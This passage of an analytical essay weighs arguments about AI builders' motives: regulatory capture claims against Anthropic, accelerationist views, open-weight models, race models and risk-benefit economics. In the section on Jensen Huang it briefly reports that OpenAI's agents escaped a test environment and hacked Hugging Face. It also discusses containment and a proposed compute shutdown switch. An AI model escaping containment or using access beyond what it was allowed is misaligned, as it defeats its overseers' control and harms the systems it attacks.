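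The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that Anthropic preferred a single national standard but had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was too slow. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that damaging startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

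The exemption is the better of these two replies. On Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, a law that costs Anthropic money and a small competitor nothing is a poor way to hold that competitor back. The point about customers is weaker, because a company could want startups that build products on Claude to prosper and startups that train rivals to Claude to fail. But the exemption doesn't help a successful newcomer for long, and it leaves out large rivals such as Meta and xAI. Amodei had told KQED (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*) that the company wanted neither to stifle competition nor to be accused of it. A company could say this out of principle or because it had thought carefully about its critics.

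Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Hoffman's firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Hoffman praised how Anthropic deploys AI, and Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's funding of legal campaigns against Trump. Neither argument shows whether the rules Anthropic prefers would hurt its competitors. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word despite having signed the 2023 pause letter. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, blamed an "AI safety industrial complex" for using California to make law for the whole country. In Yandle's terms, Sacks was accusing the bootleggers, who profit from regulation, and Krishnan the Baptists, who support it on moral grounds.

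Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summarised Sacks's account as the claim that AI safety is merely one company's commercial tactic, and called that claim convenient for accelerationists. The claim is too broad, since Geoffrey Hinton and others with nothing to sell also warn about AI risk.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House post. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks again alleged regulatory capture and predicted that a new agency would resemble the offices that license American drivers, with AI models queuing for approval.

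Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules are. He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, usually by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or models below a certain ability. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing hardware, but denied that this would leave only one or a few companies.

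Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant costs far less to open than a leading AI company. Medicines are a closer comparison, and Peltzman found that drug regulation favours large firms.

### What 17 interviews on industry influence found

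Wei and colleagues tried to find out how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industry can sway policy, and asked which mattered most. These came up most often:

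| Channel | Examples the interviewees gave | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Presenting AI policy as a race with China; steering talks towards technical detail | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings for officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Paying for university research or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models while publicising their good uses | 9 |
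| Status | Officials deferring to executives' expertise or wanting to be near them | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events | 7 |

Four interviewees named donations and gifts. Only one mentioned procedural delay, and one mentioned burying officials in information.

Interviewees most often feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors, as Andreessen and Sacks allege, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI companies weren't yet seeking protection because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

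Several of the agenda-setting examples were arguments against regulation, such as the need to beat China or the economic value of open source. None of the reported examples involved a company using the risk of extinction to frighten officials. If anything, the interviews suggest that companies appealed more to fear of China than to fear of AI.

Interviewees chosen for their expertise and availability cannot represent everyone who works on the subject. The first doubter's reason is also out of date, because Anthropic now has a large business to protect. Amodei put its annualised revenue at $7 billion in October 2025, and Kahn cites a report of $65 billion the following August. The cost of training is still a good reason to think a licence would add little to the barriers newcomers already face, although it applies less to a developer who starts from somebody else's open model.

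One former congressional staff member described almost exactly the strategy Salop and Scheffman had in mind, saying that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. Voluntary safety policies could serve this purpose, because a company that already tests its models in a certain way loses very little if the government makes everyone do the same.

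*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is unusually open to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is also wary of a central AI regulator, but finds that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors and have more often exploited existing ones. The author expects other interests to press a regulator too, including lawyers, schools and health care companies that AI might displace.

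In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news articles about major international AI events for signs of corporate influence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 established patterns and compared the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. This is evidence that companies are trying to influence policy, but it does not by itself show that they have changed policy against the public interest.

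### What it would take to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too easily. Their definition requires the industry to have repeatedly bent regulation by its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove the statement wrong.
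2. That policy moved away from this and towards the industry's interest.
3. That the industry meant to bring about the move, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A company's motive to seek regulation, or its benefit from it, is not enough to show that its risk warnings are a bid for favourable rules. Nearly every regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone looking for winners will almost certainly find some. Stigler recommended inferring a policy's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this because a company can also benefit by accident or from a rule that serves the public well.

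A leaked memo in which an AI executive looked forward to helpful regulation would not establish that the regulation turned out to be helpful. A letter from 1892 has the same weakness. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision while supervising very little, and would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records one interested observer's prediction and doesn't establish that the prediction came true.

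The Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that once decided which American airlines could enter the market, comes closest to passing the test. Critics made all three claims about it, but even in this case Carpenter and Moss find that proof of the airlines' intent and influence is still hard to find.

Sacks's accusation, as he stated it, fails at the first step because he named a motive, a method and a victim but did not say what rules the public needed. Without that standard, nobody can say whether California's law moved towards it or away from it. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the statutes a legislature has passed can serve as a proxy for the public interest, but this helps little when the dispute is over which statutes to pass. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and hardly any other goal came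 up in more than a few.

Sincere belief complicates the third step. Carpenter and Moss require that an industry knowingly push policy away from the public interest. An executive who honestly believes that a strict licence would prevent a catastrophe isn't doing that, even if the licence also ruins a competitor. But that executive could still do something close to it by choosing, among equally safe rules, the one that harms competitors most. Choices of that kind are the evidence to look for. Anthropic's support for the $500 million exemption counts in its favour, and a company that fought such an exemption without a safety reason would look much worse.

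Proof of capture would not always justify repealing a rule. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system, from weak capture, in which industry influence has made a rule worse but the rule still does more good than harm. If an AI law prevented some disasters and also gave large companies an undeserved advantage, the sensible response would usually be to amend it.

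Industries can also capture policy to weaken it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One method is for national officials to override stricter state laws. The White House sought a ten-year block on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. That attempt would need the same three-part examination as SB 53 before anyone could call it capture. Sacks's allies in the industry also have money at stake.

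### The escape and capture arguments compared

The two accusations against AI builders differ in nearly everything except whom they accuse.

| | Escape argument | Capture argument |
|---|---|---|
| Must the builders believe their own warnings? | Yes, or at least fear some disaster they think they can survive | No |
| What do they gain? | The profits of building quickly, with wealth or shelter to limit their own losses | Rules that burden or exclude competitors |
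| Who is harmed? | Everybody without similar protection | Smaller companies, developers of open models, and customers who pay more |
| What remedy follows? | Make builders bear more of the loss, through strict regulation, liability or taxes on wealth | Refuse rules that only large companies can meet, or exempt small ones |
| What would count against it? | Builders who give up large gains to reduce the danger, or whose protections would be useless in the disaster they fear | Builders who support rules that cost them more than their competitors, or oppose rules that would shut competitors out |

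The escape argument and the capture argument conflict as seriously over remedies as over what to believe. Suppose a government required every AI developer to carry $10 billion of insurance against disasters. Someone persuaded by the escape argument might welcome this, since developers would then pay for the risk they impose on others. Someone persuaded by the capture argument would object that only a handful of companies could afford it.

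Both accusations could be true of the same person. An executive might expect AI to cause mass unemployment or a survivable pandemic, support a licence that keeps competitors out, and rely on the resulting fortune for protection. The licence would make acceleration more attractive. In the earlier invented example, the builder held back because accelerating brought a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 15. If a favourable rule raised the gain to 16, the builder would go ahead even without shelter. But if the rule also made the technology safer, cutting the added chance of disaster from 15 percentage points to 5, the public might do better under it than with unregulated competitors who were all accelerating anyway.

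## The accelerationist argument that fear of AI concentrates power

Self-described accelerationists also think that talk of catastrophe helps a few people gain power, but they worry about officials at least as much as companies. They argue that a government that decides who may build AI controls the most important technology of the century, and that the companies it approves depend on staying in its favour. Marc Andreessen makes part of this argument when he charges that some safety campaigners only appear sincere and are really "bootleggers", people who stand to profit from regulation.

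### The e/acc posts and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began partly as opposition to AI safety. Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, recalled in a March 2023 Twitter discussion that the founders bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and "those that seek to control our lives" (transcript in diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023).

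In notes published in July 2022, beff and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, argue that officials see only part of what goes on in a society, and that what they do see gets less accurate as it passes up the hierarchy. They say even total surveillance would not help, because officials would still have to act on models simple enough for a person to understand. They therefore want many competing experiments. They like the idea of "network states", communities that would set up jurisdictions with different rules and compete for members and capital.

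Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023 and listed both founders and Nick Land among its patron saints. VentureBeat described it as a defence of technology and capitalism against critics alarmed by the AI boom. Jones (2023), in Fortune, quoted Andreessen's belief that the human population could easily reach 50 billion and then spread to other planets. The manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas Andreessen regards as enemies, along with monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture. Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of murder.

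Put together, the posts and the manifesto make an argument with five steps:

1. Nobody at the centre knows enough to direct AI well, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among the people who build and use it.
2. Competition and open publication keep power spread out, since customers can leave a company that abuses its position.
3. A government or cartel in control of AI would be more dangerous than AI in many hands.
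4. Warnings of catastrophe give such a government or cartel its excuse.
5. People should therefore build AI fast and openly.

Speed and openness don't have to go together. A company can race ahead while keeping its models secret, as several do.

The claim about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Andreessen cites. Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people use information that no planner could collect. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without knowing why. This is a good reason to doubt that officials could pick the best AI products, but a much weaker reason to trust the market to prevent a catastrophe, because the price of a chatbot subscription does not include the danger to people who never bought one.

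A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said the main disagreement was whether markets will make AI behave well by themselves. The commenter also defended Verdon against the charge of welcoming murderous AI. The e/acc notes do predict that conscious intelligence will outcompete unconscious "zombie" forms, but they give no experiment or historical case to support this. They also deny any particular allegiance to biological life. This is not enough reassurance for anyone who cares whether humans survive. A contributor to the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* objected that nothing becomes good merely because the universe tends towards it.

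### Peter Thiel on catastrophe and the world state

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made a religious version of the argument in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The Washington Post obtained recordings. Thiel takes nuclear war, engineered diseases and dangerous AI seriously, but he is more afraid of a ruler who gains control of the whole world by promising peace and safety to people frightened of Armageddon. He calls this ruler the Antichrist. Thiel said that in this century the Antichrist would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

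Without the theology, this argument is stronger than Andreessen's because it holds even if the danger is real. A real threat would frighten people more and give a would-be ruler a better excuse to take power.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious test of this argument. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic activities worldwide. The Soviet Union refused. In 1968 governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five states as nuclear powers and committed nearly all others to forgoing nuclear weapons. Fear of extinction helped confine the technology to a few countries, but it came nowhere near producing a world state.

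Fear of AI has so far had less effect on the American president. Donald Trump called the concern a "hoax" in September 2026 and added that a slowdown would only benefit China, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). A government could also use rivalry with China as an excuse to take charge of AI, and it would then want to speed up development. Thiel discusses that possibility much less in his lectures. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building, such as Palantir's. Thiel replied that this was obviously not what he thought he was doing.

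### Whether speed spreads power

The e/acc founders support their case for competition with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, so a society that suppresses variety adapts more slowly. Applied to companies, the simplest form is

rate of change of average growth = variance of growth rates,

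if each company keeps its own growth rate. The average rises because fast-growing companies make up more and more of the total.

Suppose two AI companies start out the same size, and one doubles every year while the other grows by half. After ten years the first is about 18 times as large and has 95% of their combined business. Average growth has improved, as the theorem predicts, but almost all the variety has gone. This kind of competition concentrates power unless newcomers keep arriving, so the cost of entry matters a great deal.

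The most capable AI models are very expensive to build. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion in an interview covered by 董 in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. Huang said the owner could rent it out for $40 billion to $50 billion a year, a high return but one available only to those with $50 billion to invest. Slashdot reported that the investor Michael Burry dismissed the recent calls for a slowdown as self-serving, but also thought that fast competition benefits the incumbents.

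Andreessen's manifesto offers a partial answer, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society. Even if that holds for AI, the estimate doesn't measure who controls the technology. Someone who pays $20 a month for a model may get far more than $20 of use from it and still have no say over how the company trains the next one. If AI creates enough value, 2% of it could also make a few people extremely rich.

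### Open-weight models as a check on concentration

Open-weight models are better evidence for the accelerationists, because people who could never afford to train such a model can run and alter it. The best ones are some months behind the best closed models. *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存* (林, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot revived the argument over whether open or closed models would win when it released an open model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that month that American companies should be free to use Chinese open models.

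A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If some measure of ability doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead has 2^(L/D) times the ability of the follower. With invented numbers, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable when ability doubles yearly, but four times as capable when it doubles every three months. Speeding everyone up equally therefore widens the gap, which promotes the concentration of power that openness counteracts.

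Open models are a fairly good check on prices, because even one that is slightly behind can limit what a closed company charges for ordinary work. According to 董, Huang told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that open models' share of the market had risen from 20% to 70%. If that is even roughly right, customers have alternatives. But the lag matters much more in a cyberattack or a military contest, or when a company uses its best model to design the next one, so open models are a poor check on the power a company gains from leading in those areas.

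Open models also spread dangerous abilities, since a criminal can download one as easily as a hospital can. Huang responded in the Axios interview that openness is best for cybersecurity because the whole technical community can inspect and test an open model. Although defenders get the same model as attackers, they have to fix every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one.

In July 2026, 25 American technology firms, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned policymakers in an open letter against restricting open-weight models too early. According to 杨, in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, the firms argued that open models spread the benefits of AI instead of leaving them with a few companies. They also argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted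 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the list of signatories. OpenAI later signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

Six weeks after the letter, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the website where developers share more than three million models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. He may well keep that promise, but the company that sells most of the chips for training AI would also own the main site for sharing open models. Control of AI infrastructure would become more concentrated even as open models gave more people access to AI.

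### What the accelerationists own

Verdon founded the AI startup Extropic, according to the podcast page for Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024). Two months after the manifesto came out, Andreessen's venture capital firm led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open models, and it later invested in Musk's xAI. Andreessen was also on the board of Meta, which was then publishing its models' weights. So the firm stood to gain from open models and from at least one of the large companies racing to build closed ones.

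Nvidia's commercial interest is especially clear. Huang also told Axios that good open models, wherever they come from, increase the use of AI and therefore the demand for computing, according to 林. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) adds that some of Nvidia's biggest customers are becoming its competitors. Because a chipmaker does best with many customers and no rivals, Nvidia has a good commercial reason to want power spread among the companies that make models, but no such reason to want it spread among chipmakers.

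### Huang's case against slowing down

In September 2026 Huang became the most prominent opponent of a slowdown. Dario Amodei had argued for one in an essay and again at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. Later that day Huang told the same audience, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He advised the industry to run as fast as it could.

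Huang's reasons come from engineering rather than thermodynamics. He thinks safety is part of good engineering, so safety and ability improve together. In a speech covered by The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026), he said that cars gained automatic emergency braking as their engines got better, and that chatbots now make fewer things up. In his view, companies may slow themselves down but should not impose this on others.

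Huang gave the fullest version of this argument to Klein, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he divided the problem into containment, which means isolating the agents properly, and alignment, which means telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. He said that a company should not release an unsafe product and would face liability if it did, and that if laboratories can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also said that Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort on verification while most AI laboratories spend 80% on capability, and he expected the laboratories to reverse their proportions. He supported outside safety auditors as well.

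Much of this would make AI safer, and some of it goes further than other executives' voluntary promises. Huang also had a fair point about power. Chief executives were now seeking exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules so they could slow down, and Huang told Klein that this was new to him, according to Dina. Competitors who agree to slow down together may be acting from real fear, but they are also agreeing to limit production, which antitrust law exists partly to prevent.

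But OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before there was any product to withhold. Liability is also limited, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds its worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Klein brought up a letter in which more than 1,300 laboratory employees wrote that competition stops each company from slowing down on its own. Huang answered that nobody was pushing the laboratories to release untested products, which is hard to reconcile with telling them to run as fast as they can. Somebody would also need the authority to inspect laboratories and close them. That requires considerable central power, and Huang doesn't explain how existing law would provide it.

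Huang's confidence also grew quickly. He had earlier advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control, but then told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He criticised Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of destruction as having no basis in science, but his own forecast of exactly zero needs at least as much evidence.

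### Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees danger both in AI and in whoever might control it. In "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), he wrote that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors and that even Mars might not be safe. But he also distrusted plans to give the technology to a single group. In each of nine polls he ran on Twitter, a majority preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly held by a company, government or international body. His followers don't represent the general public, but they are the kind of people who might be expected to favour speed.

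Buterin's proposal, d/acc, is to accelerate technology selectively. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He argues that people can govern themselves in small groups where defence is easier than attack, as the Swiss could behind their mountains. Where attack is easier, they need a powerful protector or fall to a powerful enemy. Better air filtration and faster vaccines would protect people from engineered diseases, and software with mathematically proven security would protect them from hackers. Each reduces the danger and weakens the argument for a central authority. This makes d/acc the best available reply to Thiel, who leaves people to choose between catastrophe and a world state.

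Buterin's defensive approach is less convincing against AI itself. A model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and air filters would not stop a superintelligence. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, "d/acc: one year later", Buterin proposed starting with legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI. In case that proved too weak, he also suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed new permission every week from three international bodies, and would stop if any of the three refused. The permission would cover every machine or none, so the bodies could not use it to favour one company over another. However, any one of them could halt nearly all large-scale AI computing on Earth.

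## The builders' argument that someone will build it anyway

Buterin's proposed switch would stop every company at once. Builders who fear AI say that stopping only their own work would achieve far less, because their competitors would continue. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". If powerful AI is coming whatever any one person does, someone who dreads it might still want to help build it.

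### The case in the companies' own documents

OpenAI's version of the argument, in its 2018 charter, was that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI also worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

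The promise fitted the argument, since people who build AI only because others would do it carelessly should be glad to stop when someone careful is about to succeed. But the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit it, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

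Anthropic put more weight on the need to study advanced models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic also argued that if such models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require having one. OpenAI similarly wrote, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Anthropic admitted that research done for safety could bring dangerous technology sooner, and called the choice to work on these models a balancing act.

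This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to powerful models, but a weaker reason for them to own a company that sells such models. Anthropic answered in 2023 that outsiders using a model through an interface could not examine its inner workings or retrain it. Outsiders can now do both with open-weight models that are some months behind the best. Anthropic's argument still holds for dangers that appear only in the most advanced models.

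Amodei's argument relies on competition as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can lower it for the whole industry. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

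He also thinks the benefits are too large to forgo. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn from, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Although he now wants a slower pace, he still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

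The argument against stopping alone is most explicit in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It kept some commitments that apply when it is confident that competitors are doing the same. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

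The "someone" who would build it anyway is one of a few companies, and several of them make this argument about each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Hardly any of the 72 could afford to train a leading model today.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

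*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race could end in disaster even if nobody wants one. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

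A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ times that amount, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and that win is now more dangerous. It keeps cutting until the gain equals the cost:

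s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n).

If the answer is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

If two teams start out completely safe, with µ and e both equal to 1, either can give up one percentage point of safety to raise its chance of winning by one point. This adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff, while the extra risk of disaster subtracts only 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until they reach 50%, where giving up another point would add and subtract the same 0.005. Each team still wins half the time, but the winner's AI now causes a disaster half the time, so each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With five teams, the chance of disaster would be 80%. Halving the enmity, e, would make two teams completely safe but leave five teams with a 60% chance of disaster.

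Since all the teams in this model are alike, a newcomer can only make things worse or leave them unchanged. Anthropic claims to be different. Two simple changes to the model, neither in the original paper, show what kind of difference would help. The first adds a team that never gives up any safety. The second adds safety research that every team can copy and that halves how much precautions slow a team down, so a team's score becomes c − s/2.

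| Teams in the race (µ = 1, e = 1) | Safety level of the ordinary teams | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary team | 100% | 0% |
| One ordinary team and one that never cuts safety | 82% | 12% |
| Two ordinary teams | 50% | 50% |
| Two ordinary teams and one that never cuts safety | 48% | 50% |
| Three ordinary teams | 33% | 67% |
| Three ordinary teams, with precautions at half the cost | 67% | 33% |

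A team's own caution does very little to reduce the danger. A perfectly careful team that joins two ordinary ones wins less than 4% of the time, and the others take slightly fewer precautions because of it. If it joins a team that had no competition, it starts a race. Research that makes precautions cheaper helps much more. Disaster is less likely with three ordinary teams and research that halves the cost of precautions than with two teams and no such research. A third team reduces the danger if its research cuts the cost of precautions by more than a third, and a fifth team does if its research cuts it by more than a fifth. Amodei's case for Anthropic therefore depends mainly on how much its work makes safety cheaper for other companies, and only slightly on how careful Anthropic is.

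More surprisingly, the original paper also found that the chance of disaster in its numerical case rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities or each other's. A team that knows it is slightly behind, for example, has a strong reason to gamble. Secrecy may not solve this, though. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, two companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide what their systems can do.

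Real companies don't race to a single finish line, and a losing company could cause a disaster. Still, there is some evidence that people behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choices and were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This complicates the case for a strategy that works best for the leader, since a company that takes the lead may make its competitors more inclined to develop unsafely.

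### How much risk the benefits could justify

A builder might also accept the danger for the sake of what AI could bring. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a chance of human extinction would be worth taking. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and brings a probability δ of killing everyone. Continuing is worthwhile while

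g > δ × v,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000.

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should keep running the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a 33% total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it stops after four and a half years with a total risk of 4%. With a yearly risk of 2%, society shouldn't start at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

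His second model treats AI as a single gamble: either everyone dies at once, or growth rises permanently from its usual 2% a year. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

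When γ is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life, so even infinite wealth justifies little danger. The benefit of living longer has no such limit. If AI halved the death rate, average lifespans in the model would double from 100 to 200 years, and people who would otherwise refuse a 5% risk would accept one of more than 25%.

If Jones's gamble goes wrong, everyone dies, including the people who chose to take it. Someone could therefore build AI while believing it might well kill them, without a bunker or the moral hazard that the escape argument depends on. Amodei's emphasis on curing disease fits this reasoning, but the prospect of more money is a poor fit, at least for the executives. Jones points out that rich people should be less willing to gamble their lives for higher consumption, since they already have plenty. A billionaire who takes the gamble presumably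 wants something else, such as a longer life, a better world or a place in history.

None of this justifies a company choosing for everyone. Jones's figures describe the risk that a society with shared preferences should accept, but a builder with a γ of 1 imposes the risk on people whose γ is 3. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree.

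The second model compares building AI now with never building it, but most opponents of building it now would accept it later. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if it makes the technology safer. He assumes AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so each year without it means additional deaths equal to about 0.5% of the people now alive. Counting only those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, which by this calculation is a strong argument for delay.

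### The objection from people who want a halt

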